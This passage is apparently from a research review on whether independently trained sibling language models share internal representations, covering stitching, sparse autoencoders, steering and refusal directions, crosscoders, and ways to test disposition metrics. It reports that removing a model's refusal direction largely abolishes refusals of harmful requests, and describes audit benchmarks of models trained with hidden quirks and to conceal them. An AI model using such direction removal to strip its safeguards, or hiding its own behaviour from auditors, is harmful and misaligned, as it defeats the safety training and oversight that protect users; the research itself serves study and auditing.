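A trained layer may do more than translate, however. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) got high accuracy from small image networks even when the source layer came much later in its network than the receiving layer did in the other. They suspect that the stitch finds a different representation from the one the receiver normally gets, but one that leads to similar answers. This is plausible because most of the processing is already done by a late layer, so the stitch may only have to pass on the answer.

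Researchers can also fit the new layer directly to the receiver's activations instead of training it on the task. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares the two methods. A rotation is even more restricted. Chang and colleagues point out that it cannot create a direction, so if a rotated direction works, the information in it came from the donor model. The stitching score is an average, like loss, so it can hide rare misbehavior.

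### Feature dictionaries in nine Pythia siblings

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested autoencoders on nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. Researchers usually compare two dictionaries by looking for pairs of features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity. By this measure, the siblings had learned the same features. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93.

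McCann then applied one seed's autoencoder to the other seeds' activations. Explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was always negative from the end of the third layer (of six) onward. A Procrustes rotation fitted on one batch of text raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotations looked random. A direction and its rotated counterpart had an average cosine of 0.0006, and the spread of rotation angles was indistinguishable from that of random rotations. Reordering neurons barely brought the siblings closer, which fits the evidence from loss barriers that permutation is only one of the symmetries separating transformers.

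This makes the 99% figure hard to explain. If a random rotation separates two models' features, the best match for a feature among about 4,000 candidates in 512 dimensions should have a cosine similarity below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started training from the same random weights, with many of their features barely moving. The match would then result from that shared starting point, and we could learn little from it about the language models.

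The recovery after rotation is also less impressive than it looks. McCann ran the same tests on a toy model with 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. There, the autoencoder reconstructed rotated activations with an explained variance of about 0.98, but it scored 0.94 to 0.98 on pure noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. So a high score may require little more than activations with the right covariance, which a rotation can roughly produce.

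Firing patterns are a stricter test, because they show whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. The average correlation between siblings was at most 0.08 without rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it, depending on the layer. With rotation, between 15% and 51% of features had correlations above 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.44 leaves about 80% of the variance in a feature's activity unexplained.

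McCann concludes that independently trained transformers compute the same function in rotated coordinates, and that a small part of the difference is not a rotation. The firing patterns suggest that this part is not so small. Fehlauer and colleagues' KL comparisons also showed that siblings of this size make measurably different predictions. But weak correlations do not prove that two models behave differently. The toy siblings' features had firing patterns that correlated at only 0.27 to 0.74 after rotation, even though the models' outputs were nearly identical, with a KL divergence below 0.0002.

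### Steering vectors and the refusal direction

McCann also built three steering vectors in one Pythia sibling and applied them to other siblings without rotating them. The vectors were for sentiment, a pattern in how sentences use names, and the size of numbers. Each vector changed the other siblings' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as it changed those of the model it came from.

McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the experiment does not show that the vectors pushed the siblings the opposite way. It measured the size of the change as a KL divergence, which has no sign. A vector that points in a meaningless direction could badly disrupt a model's predictions without making its text more positive or negative. The paper recommends rotating a steering vector before using it on a sibling but gives no results for rotated vectors.

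Chang and colleagues tested rotation on the refusal direction, using twelve safety-trained models from three pretraining runs of one data recipe. Models from the same run had nearly parallel refusal directions, with an average cosine of 0.947. Between runs, the average was −0.021, and every pair was within 0.046 of zero. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so before rotation the directions from different runs were essentially unrelated.

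The group then intervened on each model with a refusal direction from another run and measured how much its refusal rate on plainly harmful requests changed. They divided this change by the change that the model's own refusal direction produced, so a value of 1 means that the two directions had the same effect.

| Direction used | Average relative effect | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same run, another post-training seed, not rotated | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
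| Another run, not rotated | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Another run, rotated | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| Another run, rotated by a mismatched map | 0.04 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
| Random direction (three models only) | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

Before the experiment, the group decided to count a transfer as successful if its effect was at least 0.5 and at least 0.3 larger than the mismatched map's effect. Rotated directions met this standard in 11 of the 12 models. A second way of fitting the rotation also succeeded in 11 but failed in a different model, so the first method's failure probably has more to do with the map than with the model.

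The last two rows of the table are controls. The random direction tests whether any disturbance of the same kind would change refusals, perhaps by damaging the model. To make the mismatched map, the researchers paired each prompt's activations in one model with a different prompt's activations in the other and fitted a rotation as before. This preserves the overall shape of both sets of activations but removes the information about which prompt corresponds to which. If the mismatched map had worked as well as the proper one, the proper map's success would not have depended on the two models representing the same prompts in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the same two kinds of control for steering between models of different widths.

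Unrotated directions from another run raised some refusal rates and lowered others, always by less than two percentage points, so the inversion that McCann reports does not appear here. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the interventions differed and a disturbance can change many predictions without affecting whether a model refuses.

### Transfer within one run

Directions persist much better within a single run. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, from 17 checkpoints across the training of OLMo-3-7B. The traits were evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. They extracted the vectors by having the model continue descriptions of a character who had the trait or its opposite.

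Vectors from checkpoints after 0.22% of pretraining could steer the finished assistant without rotation, even though the model had since gone through the rest of pretraining and three stages of post-training. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so about 30% of their length pointed along the final direction. That may be enough to steer with, whereas vectors from different sibling runs have essentially no overlap without alignment.

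Vectors from later in pretraining generally steered the assistant more strongly. When the group repeated the experiment on Apertus-8B, a model from another developer, "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the assistant, but the impoliteness and sycophancy vectors from the same period mostly still worked.

An autoencoder seems to tolerate less change in the model than a steering vector does. McCann trained one on a Pythia checkpoint from step 3,000 and applied it to the same run's final model, at step 143,000. Explained variance was −0.86 without rotation and 0.73 with it. The size of the rotation implies that an average direction had a cosine of 0.72 with its later counterpart, far above the 0.0006 between seeds. That is close enough for a steering vector to keep much of its effect, but an autoencoder needs thousands of features to be right at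 once. This comparison covers only one pair of checkpoints and one layer.

Shared ancestry does not guarantee transfer either. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, and moved them between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same model. The transferred vectors gave between −34% and 94% of the gain from the recipient's own vectors, where a negative figure means the recipient got worse. With Llama 3.1 8B, vectors kept 74% of the gain when moved from the base model to the instruction-tuned version, but only 28% when moved the other way.

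### Transfer between sizes and architectures

Some tools carry over between models that are not siblings. Chang and colleagues cite two studies that transferred refusal between models. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used a map to transfer it between models of two sizes, and Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used a rotation to transfer it to other architectures. McCann cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who fitted maps between language models of different sizes and saved computation by initializing a larger model's autoencoder from a small model's.

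These results make it more plausible that siblings share a usable refusal direction. But if refusal carries over between models with different architectures, transfer should succeed for almost any pair, so its success is not a sensitive test of whether two runs of one recipe behave alike.

*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) describes the same situation in image models trained on different data. The models arranged images similarly but in different coordinates, so their CKA was high from the start, while the cosine between their activations improved only after a Procrustes fit.

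### What a successful or failed transfer means

Suppose two siblings, A and B, refuse a request whenever their activation along the refusal direction is above 1. On one request, A's activation is 1.5 and B's is 0.5, and on another the values are reversed. A refuses only the first request and B only the second. Adding 1 along the direction makes both models refuse both requests, and subtracting 1 makes them comply with both. The steering vector therefore works on both models, even though they disagree on both requests without it.

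The models Chang and colleagues studied show a milder version of this. Rotated directions worked in 11 of 12 models, even though refusal profiles from different runs of the same recipe correlate at only about 0.81. A successful transfer shows that both models have a direction that can change refusals. Checking whether they use it on the same prompts requires comparing the activations along it for each prompt.

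The transferred direction may not be one the second model normally uses. In three of the twelve models, rotated directions with a cosine of only about 0.5 to the closest of the model's own candidate directions had relative effects of 0.90 to 1.20. In three others, directions with cosines above 0.9 had relative effects of only 0.59 to 0.79. If the rotation had recovered each model's own direction, better alignment should have produced a stronger effect. The first group is easy to explain, because a model's own direction already removes most refusals and a partly aligned one can reach the same limit. This does not explain the second group, and Chang and colleagues conclude that they have not shown that the transferred direction is the second model's own.

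A probe that transfers is even weaker evidence. It shows that the second model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use that information when generating text.

It is also hard to interpret a steering vector's failure to transfer. Without a rotation, the vector may fail only because the two models use different coordinates, and with one, it may fail because the rotation aligned the relevant direction badly. The failure would be more informative if other steering vectors worked in the same model after the same rotation.

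The steering vector may also have been unreliable to begin with. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested vectors for 36 behaviors in a single model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Their effects varied widely, and on some prompts a vector pushed the model away from the intended behavior. Vectors worked better when the pairs of examples used to build them gave similar directions.

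In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) divided the squared distance between the average activations for the two kinds of example by the total variance within each kind. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered the model. A researcher can compute the ratio in both siblings before attempting a transfer. If it is low in either, a failed transfer is weak evidence that the siblings have diverged.

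The similarity between two steering vectors' directions doesn't reliably indicate how well either one works, so their effects need to be tested directly. Braun found that vectors built from different kinds of prompt for the same behavior pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a steering vector five times for one task in one model, changing only the seed, and the vectors had low cosines with one another. Conversely, in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors built from different datasets in Qwen 3.5 9B had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them did not change the model's behavior.

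A low cosine between two siblings' vectors, even after rotation, may be no lower than the cosine between two vectors from one model. Researchers can measure that noise floor by building several vectors in each sibling from separate sets of examples. They can then divide the effect of each transferred vector by the effect of the recipient's own vector, as Chang and colleagues did, to avoid mistaking a model that is hard to steer for one that differs greatly from its sibling.

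## Do siblings produce the same behavior by the same internal mechanism?

Siblings seem to produce the same behavior by broadly similar mechanisms that differ in detail. For refusal, separate pretraining runs appear to rely on a similar internal quantity, but its value on the same prompt differs between runs.

"The same mechanism" can mean several things. Both models may contain the same feature, such as a direction that promotes refusal. Matching components, such as particular neurons or attention heads, may produce the behavior in both models. Or the same internal quantity may cause the behavior on the same prompts. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, two models could both have a refusal direction but compute it with different heads.

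The finding that a rotated refusal direction works in another run supports only the claim about features. Chang and colleagues also tested whether the same quantity drives refusal on the same prompts.

### Projections on the refusal direction

A prompt's projection on the refusal direction is *h* · *u*, where *h* is the model's activation at a chosen layer and token, and *u* is the model's own refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Because each model uses its own direction, researchers can compare projections between siblings without rotating one model's activations to align with the other's.

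Refusal clearly depends on this direction in the twelve models the group studied most closely, which came from three pretraining runs. Removing each model's own direction raised the average non-refusal rate on plainly harmful requests from 26% to 94%. Every model also tended to refuse jailbreak prompts more often when their projections onto the direction were larger.

To test whether projections also explain why siblings differ, the group compared pairs of models from different runs of one recipe. For each prompt, they subtracted one model's projection from the other's and did the same with refusal rates. They then correlated the two lists of differences and corrected for noise.

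They had first chosen layer 11 (of layers 0 to 15) and the prompt's second-to-last token, because the refusal direction passed their selection tests there in the most models. They later searched across layers and tokens in the twelve models and chose layer 13 and the last token instead. They registered that choice before testing it on models from the other 24 data recipes. Over 72 pairs of those models, the correlation between differences in projection and differences in refusal was 0.575 at layer 13 and 0.306 at layer 11. Projection differences therefore account for about a third of the variance in refusal differences at layer 13 and less than a tenth at layer 11. Layer 13 gave the higher correlation in all 24 recipes, so the search is unlikely to have picked it by luck.

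The size of an internal difference was a poor guide to its importance. In the twelve models, the projections of different runs diverged most, relative to those of same-run copies, at layers and tokens where the differences were almost unrelated to refusal (correlations of at most 0.08). A researcher who looked only for the largest difference between siblings would have chosen one of these locations.

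### Giving one model the other's projections

A correlation could also arise if something else caused the refusal and the projection merely reflected it. Chang and colleagues therefore changed the projections directly, using a variant of an interchange intervention. Let A be the model they edited and B a model from another run of the same recipe. They expressed each model's projections as standard deviations above or below that model's average. If a prompt scored 0.5 in A and 1.2 in B, they added 0.7 of A's standard deviations along A's refusal direction. They did this at layer 13, at the prompt's last token and at every token A then generated.

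The result is a closure ratio:

closure = [*r*(A′, B) − *r*(A, B)] / [*r*(A, A₂) − *r*(A, B)]

Here *r* is the corrected correlation between two refusal profiles, A′ is the edited model, and A₂ is a same-run copy of A. A closure of 0 means the edit brought A no closer to B, and 1 means it made A as similar to B as A is to its own copy. In the first three pairs, the edit raised the correlation with B from about 0.82 to about 0.90, while same-run copies correlated at about 0.984. The edit closed about 0.08 of the 0.164 gap, or roughly half.

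| Values given to model A | Pairs | Mean closure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B's projection on each prompt | 12 | 0.492 |
| The projections of B's same-run copy | 3 | 0.498 |
| B's projections, assigned to the wrong prompts | 3 | −1.229 |
| B's projections at layer 11 | 3 | 0.029 |

Assigning the values to the wrong prompts lowered A's correlation with B to roughly 0.62, so the edit depended on matching each value to its prompt. With matched prompts, the edit changed A's average non-refusal rate by at most 1.4 points, so it mostly changed which requests A refused rather than how many.

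This success may have been partly expected, because B's projections predict B's refusals and moving A along its refusal direction is already known to change what A refuses. The edit therefore uses information about B's refusals to change A's. It shows that this quantity is enough to move A's pattern toward B's, but not that it caused the original difference. The correlation of 0.575 makes a causal role more plausible because it comes from unedited models.

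The other half of the gap could come from activations in other directions or other layers, or from differences in how later layers use the projection. The edit was also crude because it added the same amount at every generated token. Even for the half it covers, the experiment does not explain why the two runs compute different projections for the same request. All twelve pairs came from one data recipe at 1B parameters, and closure in individual pairs ranged from 0.395 to 0.622.

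### A misleading direction for harm

The group also built a harm direction to compare with the refusal direction. They used the same instructions but took activations at the last token of the instruction itself. At first, the siblings seemed to differ greatly along the harm direction. At layer 11 in the twelve models, harm projections correlated at 1.000 between same-run copies but at only 0.409 between runs.

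The results were different with all 25 recipes at layer 13. Projections from different runs correlated at about 0.99 in 21 recipes and at 0.41 to 0.45 in the other four, where a single run in each recipe lowered the correlation. The instruction's last token explained at least 97% of the variance in harm projections in 71 of the 75 runs, but no more than 5% in those four runs. The last token probably had such a large effect because 84% of the harmful example instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. So in most runs the "harm direction" largely detected how an instruction ended, and it is unknown what it detected in the other four.

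The low correlation was therefore not evidence that pretraining runs represent harm differently. Differences in harm projection were also only weakly correlated with differences in refusal (at most 0.14 in absolute value).

Chang and colleagues then checked whether last tokens could also explain their main result. These tokens accounted for 19% to 57% of the variance in refusal projections at layer 13. But the correlation between differences in projection and differences in refusal barely changed, to 0.580, when they removed each token's average effect. It was still 0.528 after they controlled for how strongly the model's activations at that layer already favored a refusal as the next output.

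### Matching neurons and attention heads

Research on whether siblings use the same components has mostly involved small base models, which don't refuse requests. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and found its most correlated partner in each of the other models. They averaged each neuron's correlations with its partners, then subtracted a baseline computed the same way after randomly mixing the neurons within each of the other models. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

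Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 Medium model, or about 1.3%, passed the test for universality. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Universal neurons usually had clear meanings. For instance, some were active in medical text and others immediately after a comma.

This method should detect rare features better than an average over all text does. If a neuron is active on one token in 100,000, its correlation with a neuron in the other model depends mostly on whether both are active on the same few tokens. But a low correlation doesn't show that a function is missing from the other model, which may spread the same computation over several neurons.

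*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training. More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints, and disabling them significantly raised the loss. This shows that the neurons are important, but not necessarily because they are universal. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so disabling them would be expected to raise the loss more anyway.

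Attention heads match better than neurons in some layers. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small architectures with up to 50 seeds each and compared how strongly each head attended to each earlier token. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between a head and its best match in another run was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least consistent in deeper models, and longer prompts lowered the similarity. The first token can attend only to itself in every head, which guarantees some similarity between any two heads, so 0.70 may overstate how much they agree.

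Switching the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which handles weight decay differently, made attention heads in the deeper models considerably more consistent across seeds while barely changing perplexity. Two training methods can therefore produce models that perform about equally well but differ in how reproducible their internal components are.

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more consistent than the heads that write to it. They measured this with CKA, so the result doesn't rule out differences in low-variance directions, and the refusal direction may be one of these.

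### Susceptibility maps

A model can also assign the same job to different heads. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, examined four seeds of a three-million-parameter model with 16 attention heads in two layers. They measured each head's susceptibility for a given token, which is

−Cov(change in overall loss from disturbing the head, loss on the token − overall loss)

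The group computed the covariance over many small random changes to the weights. A negative susceptibility means changes to the head that hurt the model overall tend to hurt this prediction even more, which suggests the head supports the prediction. A positive value suggests the head works against it. Each token in context gets 16 numbers. The group used UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, to place tokens with similar numbers near each other on a map.

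The four maps had very similar layouts. Induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, formed a distinct region in each, but the heads responsible for it differed. One seed used heads 6 and 7 of the second layer, another used heads 1 and 3, and the other two used a single head each. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, but renumbering can't turn one head into two, so induction was distributed across heads differently depending on the seed.

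The maps also differed in the "spacing fin", the group's name for a cluster of space characters that follow other spaces. It separated from the rest of the map during training in two of the four seeds, and the group did not investigate why. They acknowledge a tension between wanting a method to show what seeds share and wanting it to reveal meaningful differences.

In the seed studied most closely, one direction accounted for 95% of the variance in susceptibility, and the spacing fin was not visible in a plot of the three largest directions. A rare difference in disposition between siblings could be just as hard to see. The group compared the seeds mainly by eye, and UMAP can distort large distances, so the maps don't provide a similarity score that researchers could check against refusal profiles.

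### Feature dictionaries that differ within one model

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model differ in the features they find, so differences between autoencoders trained on two siblings don't by themselves show that the siblings contain different features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They matched features one to one and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M and 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others.

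These figures set a noise floor for comparing siblings. If dictionaries from two siblings share only 35% of their features, the mismatch may come from how the dictionaries were trained rather than from a difference between the siblings. The figures also support the suspicion that McCann's near-perfect matches between sibling dictionaries came from the dictionaries' shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about an earlier comparison across layers of Gemma 2, in which every autoencoder had started from the same seed.

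Training sparse autoencoders on more data makes their features more reproducible, but it may not be enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction quality with these smaller amounts of data was already close to that of the 500-million-token autoencoder, so good reconstruction is no evidence that an autoencoder's individual features are reproducible.

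Some of the unmatched features may represent the same information in different ways. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests this with an artificial dictionary of 100 features, 20 of which lie in one plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but found different directions for those 20, because many sets of directions can span the same plane. Comparing the spaces that groups of features span may therefore be more reliable than matching features one by one.

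Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features appeared in all nine autoencoders, while the least active had no counterparts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also describes rare and context-specific features as less stable. A feature for an unusual kind of refusal could therefore be missing from one sibling's dictionary even if both models have it.

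### Training one dictionary on two models

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models at once, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. ("Model diffing" means looking for internal differences between models.) Both models process the same text, and one encoder turns their combined activations into a list of feature strengths. Each feature has one strength per token, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model. The decoder reconstructs each model's activation from the shared strengths and that model's directions.

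A shared feature can point in unrelated directions in the two models, so a crosscoder needs no rotation, which makes it attractive for siblings. To sort the features, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions, *a* in model A and *b* in model B:

relative length = ½ × [1 + (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)]

A value near 0 marks a feature as exclusive to A, a value near 1 as exclusive to B, and a value near 0.5 as shared.

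Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many features sorted this way only appear to be exclusive to one model. The original method penalizes the length of each direction to keep the number of active features small. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it is active, and its direction has length 1.5 in B and 0.5 in A. If the penalty equals the length, minimizing the squared error plus the penalty shortens each direction by 0.5, to 1 in B and 0 in A. The feature then looks exclusive to B even though A has it too, an error the paper calls complete shrinkage. In a related error, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one feature in B and different features in A, so the concept again looks exclusive.

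To detect both errors, the group took each supposedly exclusive feature and calculated how much of it would best help reconstruct the other model's activations. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed this test. To fix this, the group replaced the length penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. After the change, most of the features that seemed exclusive to the chat model were in fact exclusive to it.

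Some of these features concerned refusal. One was active on requests for harmful instructions. Another was active on a statement of dislike for French people but not on a question about building a bomb. A researcher would want to find such distinctions between siblings that refuse different requests.

The group also tested whether the exclusive features affected behavior. They ranked the features by relative length, added the top half to the base model's activations, and passed the result through the chat model's later layers. This halved the KL divergence from the real chat model near the start of a reply, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. Over full replies, though, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured. A difference between two models may therefore be absent from the crosscoder's dictionary.

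Exclusive features can also be hard to understand. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that these features tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix unrelated concepts.

### Could a crosscoder compare siblings?

No published study appears to have trained a crosscoder on two pretraining runs of the same recipe. Researchers have used crosscoders on models before and after fine-tuning, and on checkpoints of a single run, as in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares unrelated models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It uses steering to check that features relevant to behavior have an effect. So there is no obvious technical obstacle to comparing siblings.

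The results might still be misleading, because a crosscoder gives each feature only one strength per token. It can't represent a feature that both models have but that is strong in A and weak in B on a particular request. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text. If siblings differ in refusal mainly because their projections onto a shared direction differ, as Chang and colleagues' results suggest, a crosscoder could report that one direction as several exclusive refusal features.

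A second method, stage-wise model diffing, is less suited to separate pretraining runs. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts with an autoencoder trained on a model before fine-tuning, then fine-tunes the autoencoder to track how the model changes. This could work for siblings branched from the same trained model, but siblings from separate runs have no such model in common.

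Any crosscoder comparison would also need a noise floor. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, warns that they can produce apparently exclusive features even when there is no systematic difference. It accepts a result only if the crosscoder has at least twice as many such features as a control without a real difference. For siblings, the control could be a crosscoder trained on two copies from the same run. The copies have nearly identical refusal profiles, so most of the refusal features this crosscoder labeled exclusive would probably be false positives.

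## How can a metric be tested for sensitivity to dispositions?

To test whether a metric responds to dispositions, researchers need some sibling pairs that differ in a disposition and others that don't, all with nearly equal losses. The metric passes if it gives larger scores to the pairs that differ.

A simple way to grade a metric is to draw one pair from each group at random and measure how often the differing pair gets the larger score. This fraction is 0.5 for a useless metric and 1 for a perfect one. Researchers should grade the gap in loss the same way. If its grade is well above 0.5, the groups aren't well matched on loss, and other metrics may score well only because they reflect differences in how well the models trained.

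The models in matching and differing pairs also need to be equally closely related. If every differing pair comes from two pretraining runs and every matching pair consists of same-run copies, any metric that detects shared ancestry will pass, even the cosine between raw weights. This is hard to avoid with natural pairs. Among the 1B models of Chang and colleagues, every pair from separate runs of one recipe had less similar refusal profiles than the least similar pair of same-run copies, so no separate-run pair was close enough to count as a match. With such models, it makes more sense to test whether a metric ranks the separate-run pairs by similarity in the same order as their refusal profiles do.

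Calling a pair "matching" also requires evidence, because a nonsignificant difference may only mean that the test was too small. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, fix a margin in advance and accept two training methods as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside it. For two models that answer the same prompts, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the number of prompts that provides an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero:

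*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

If two siblings disagree on 10% of prompts, it takes about 1,550 prompts to show that their refusal rates are within a 2-point margin of each other. This test compares only the average rates, so the siblings could pass it while disagreeing on 10% of prompts.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, comes closest to a full test of this kind. Each model answered every question twice, to show how much the results vary when nothing has changed. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, about what chance predicts. Kaplan then created differences of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that were subtly harmful. Kaplan fine-tuned the comparison model the same way,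 but on correct answers only.

Correct advice alone moved the model's activations along a "power-seeking" direction, although the model's behavior did not become less aligned. Adding harmful content moved them further, by about half as much. Without the correct-advice control, comparing the harmful version with the original model would have made the metric look far more sensitive to a disposition than it was.

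Whether a pair differs can also depend on a setting such as step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning off, the version trained on 75% harmful answers gave aligned answers about self-interest 30.4 percentage points less often than the control, but the gap was only 1.2 points with reasoning on.

### Ordering pairs by kinship

The kinship ladder, which orders pairs of models by shared ancestry, is an easy first check because public model suites already contain most of the pairs. If same-run copies score no more alike than separate runs on a metric, that metric is missing whatever makes the separate runs' refusals differ.

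Passing proves much less, because a metric can pass by detecting shared ancestry, which is not a disposition. The cosine similarity between raw weights, for example, is much higher for same-seed reruns than for runs with different seeds, yet the reruns' refusals were only slightly more alike. A metric can also fail without being faulty. On harmless prompts, the refusal profiles themselves were less similar between same-seed reruns than between same-recipe pairs.

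For jailbreaks, the ladder has only one large step, between pairs that share a base model and pairs that don't. It therefore mostly tests whether a metric can detect a shared base model, so it is better for ruling metrics out than for choosing among them.

### Planting a known difference

Researchers can also train a quirk into one model, so that they know what a metric should find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery, deferring to mistaken users or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behavior, then trained all of them not to admit it, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent questioned each model, using various tools, and made ten guesses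 about its quirk.

The agent's average success ranged from 51.3% on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training to 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training. Tools that read or changed activations raised success on the first group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3.8 points on the second. A metric that detects one kind of planted quirk may therefore miss another.

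Planted quirks may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference in activations on this unrelated text revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An agent given this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. According to the paper, the traces may come from overfitting to training examples that all share a subject. Mixing in pretraining text mostly removed them, though it sometimes weakened the planted behavior too. Two pretraining runs on the same corpus probably don't differ so obviously, because neither trained on narrow data that the other lacked.

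Planted models may not have the same loss as their originals. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment, reports that planted models predicted web text less well than their originals and were considerably worse at following instructions. Versions of Qwen3-14B trained on AuditBench documents mentioned the fictional model or company from those documents in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. In the comments, one reader argued that worse prediction of web text may not matter for an assistant, and an AuditBench developer pointed out that the benchmark's core results used the Llama versions. A gap in loss is still a problem for testing a metric, even if the assistant works well, because loss alone would then distinguish the planted model from its original.

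Some planted behaviors are also too weak to use. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its quirk on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the quirk more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 points.

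Most of these experiments compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. For example, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, used a modified crosscoder to recover directions responsible for planted behavior in ten fine-tuned models. The two models in each comparison start from the same weights, so nearly every difference between them comes from the fine-tuning. Models from separate pretraining runs would also differ in thousands of harmless ways, and a metric would have to distinguish the planted behavior from those differences.

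A fairer experiment would take two pretraining runs, A and B, and make two versions of each. One version learns the quirk, and the other gets the same amount of harmless training in the same format. Both training sets should include ordinary pretraining text.

| Version of A | Version of B | Do they differ in the quirk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quirk | Harmless | Yes |
| Harmless | Quirk | Yes |
| Harmless | Harmless | No |
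| Quirk | Quirk | No |

The models in all four pairs are related in the same way, so a metric that scores the first two pairs higher must be responding to the planted training. If it still scores them higher when the harmless version learns a different, innocuous habit, it is probably not just detecting that one model had unusual training. None of the auditing experiments above used separate pretraining runs in this way.

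### Predicting dispositions from base models

A more demanding test is to compute a metric on base models, give them identical post-training, and check whether the metric predicted how their dispositions would differ. This test doesn't require artificial quirks, and a metric that passed would let developers compare runs before paying for safety training.

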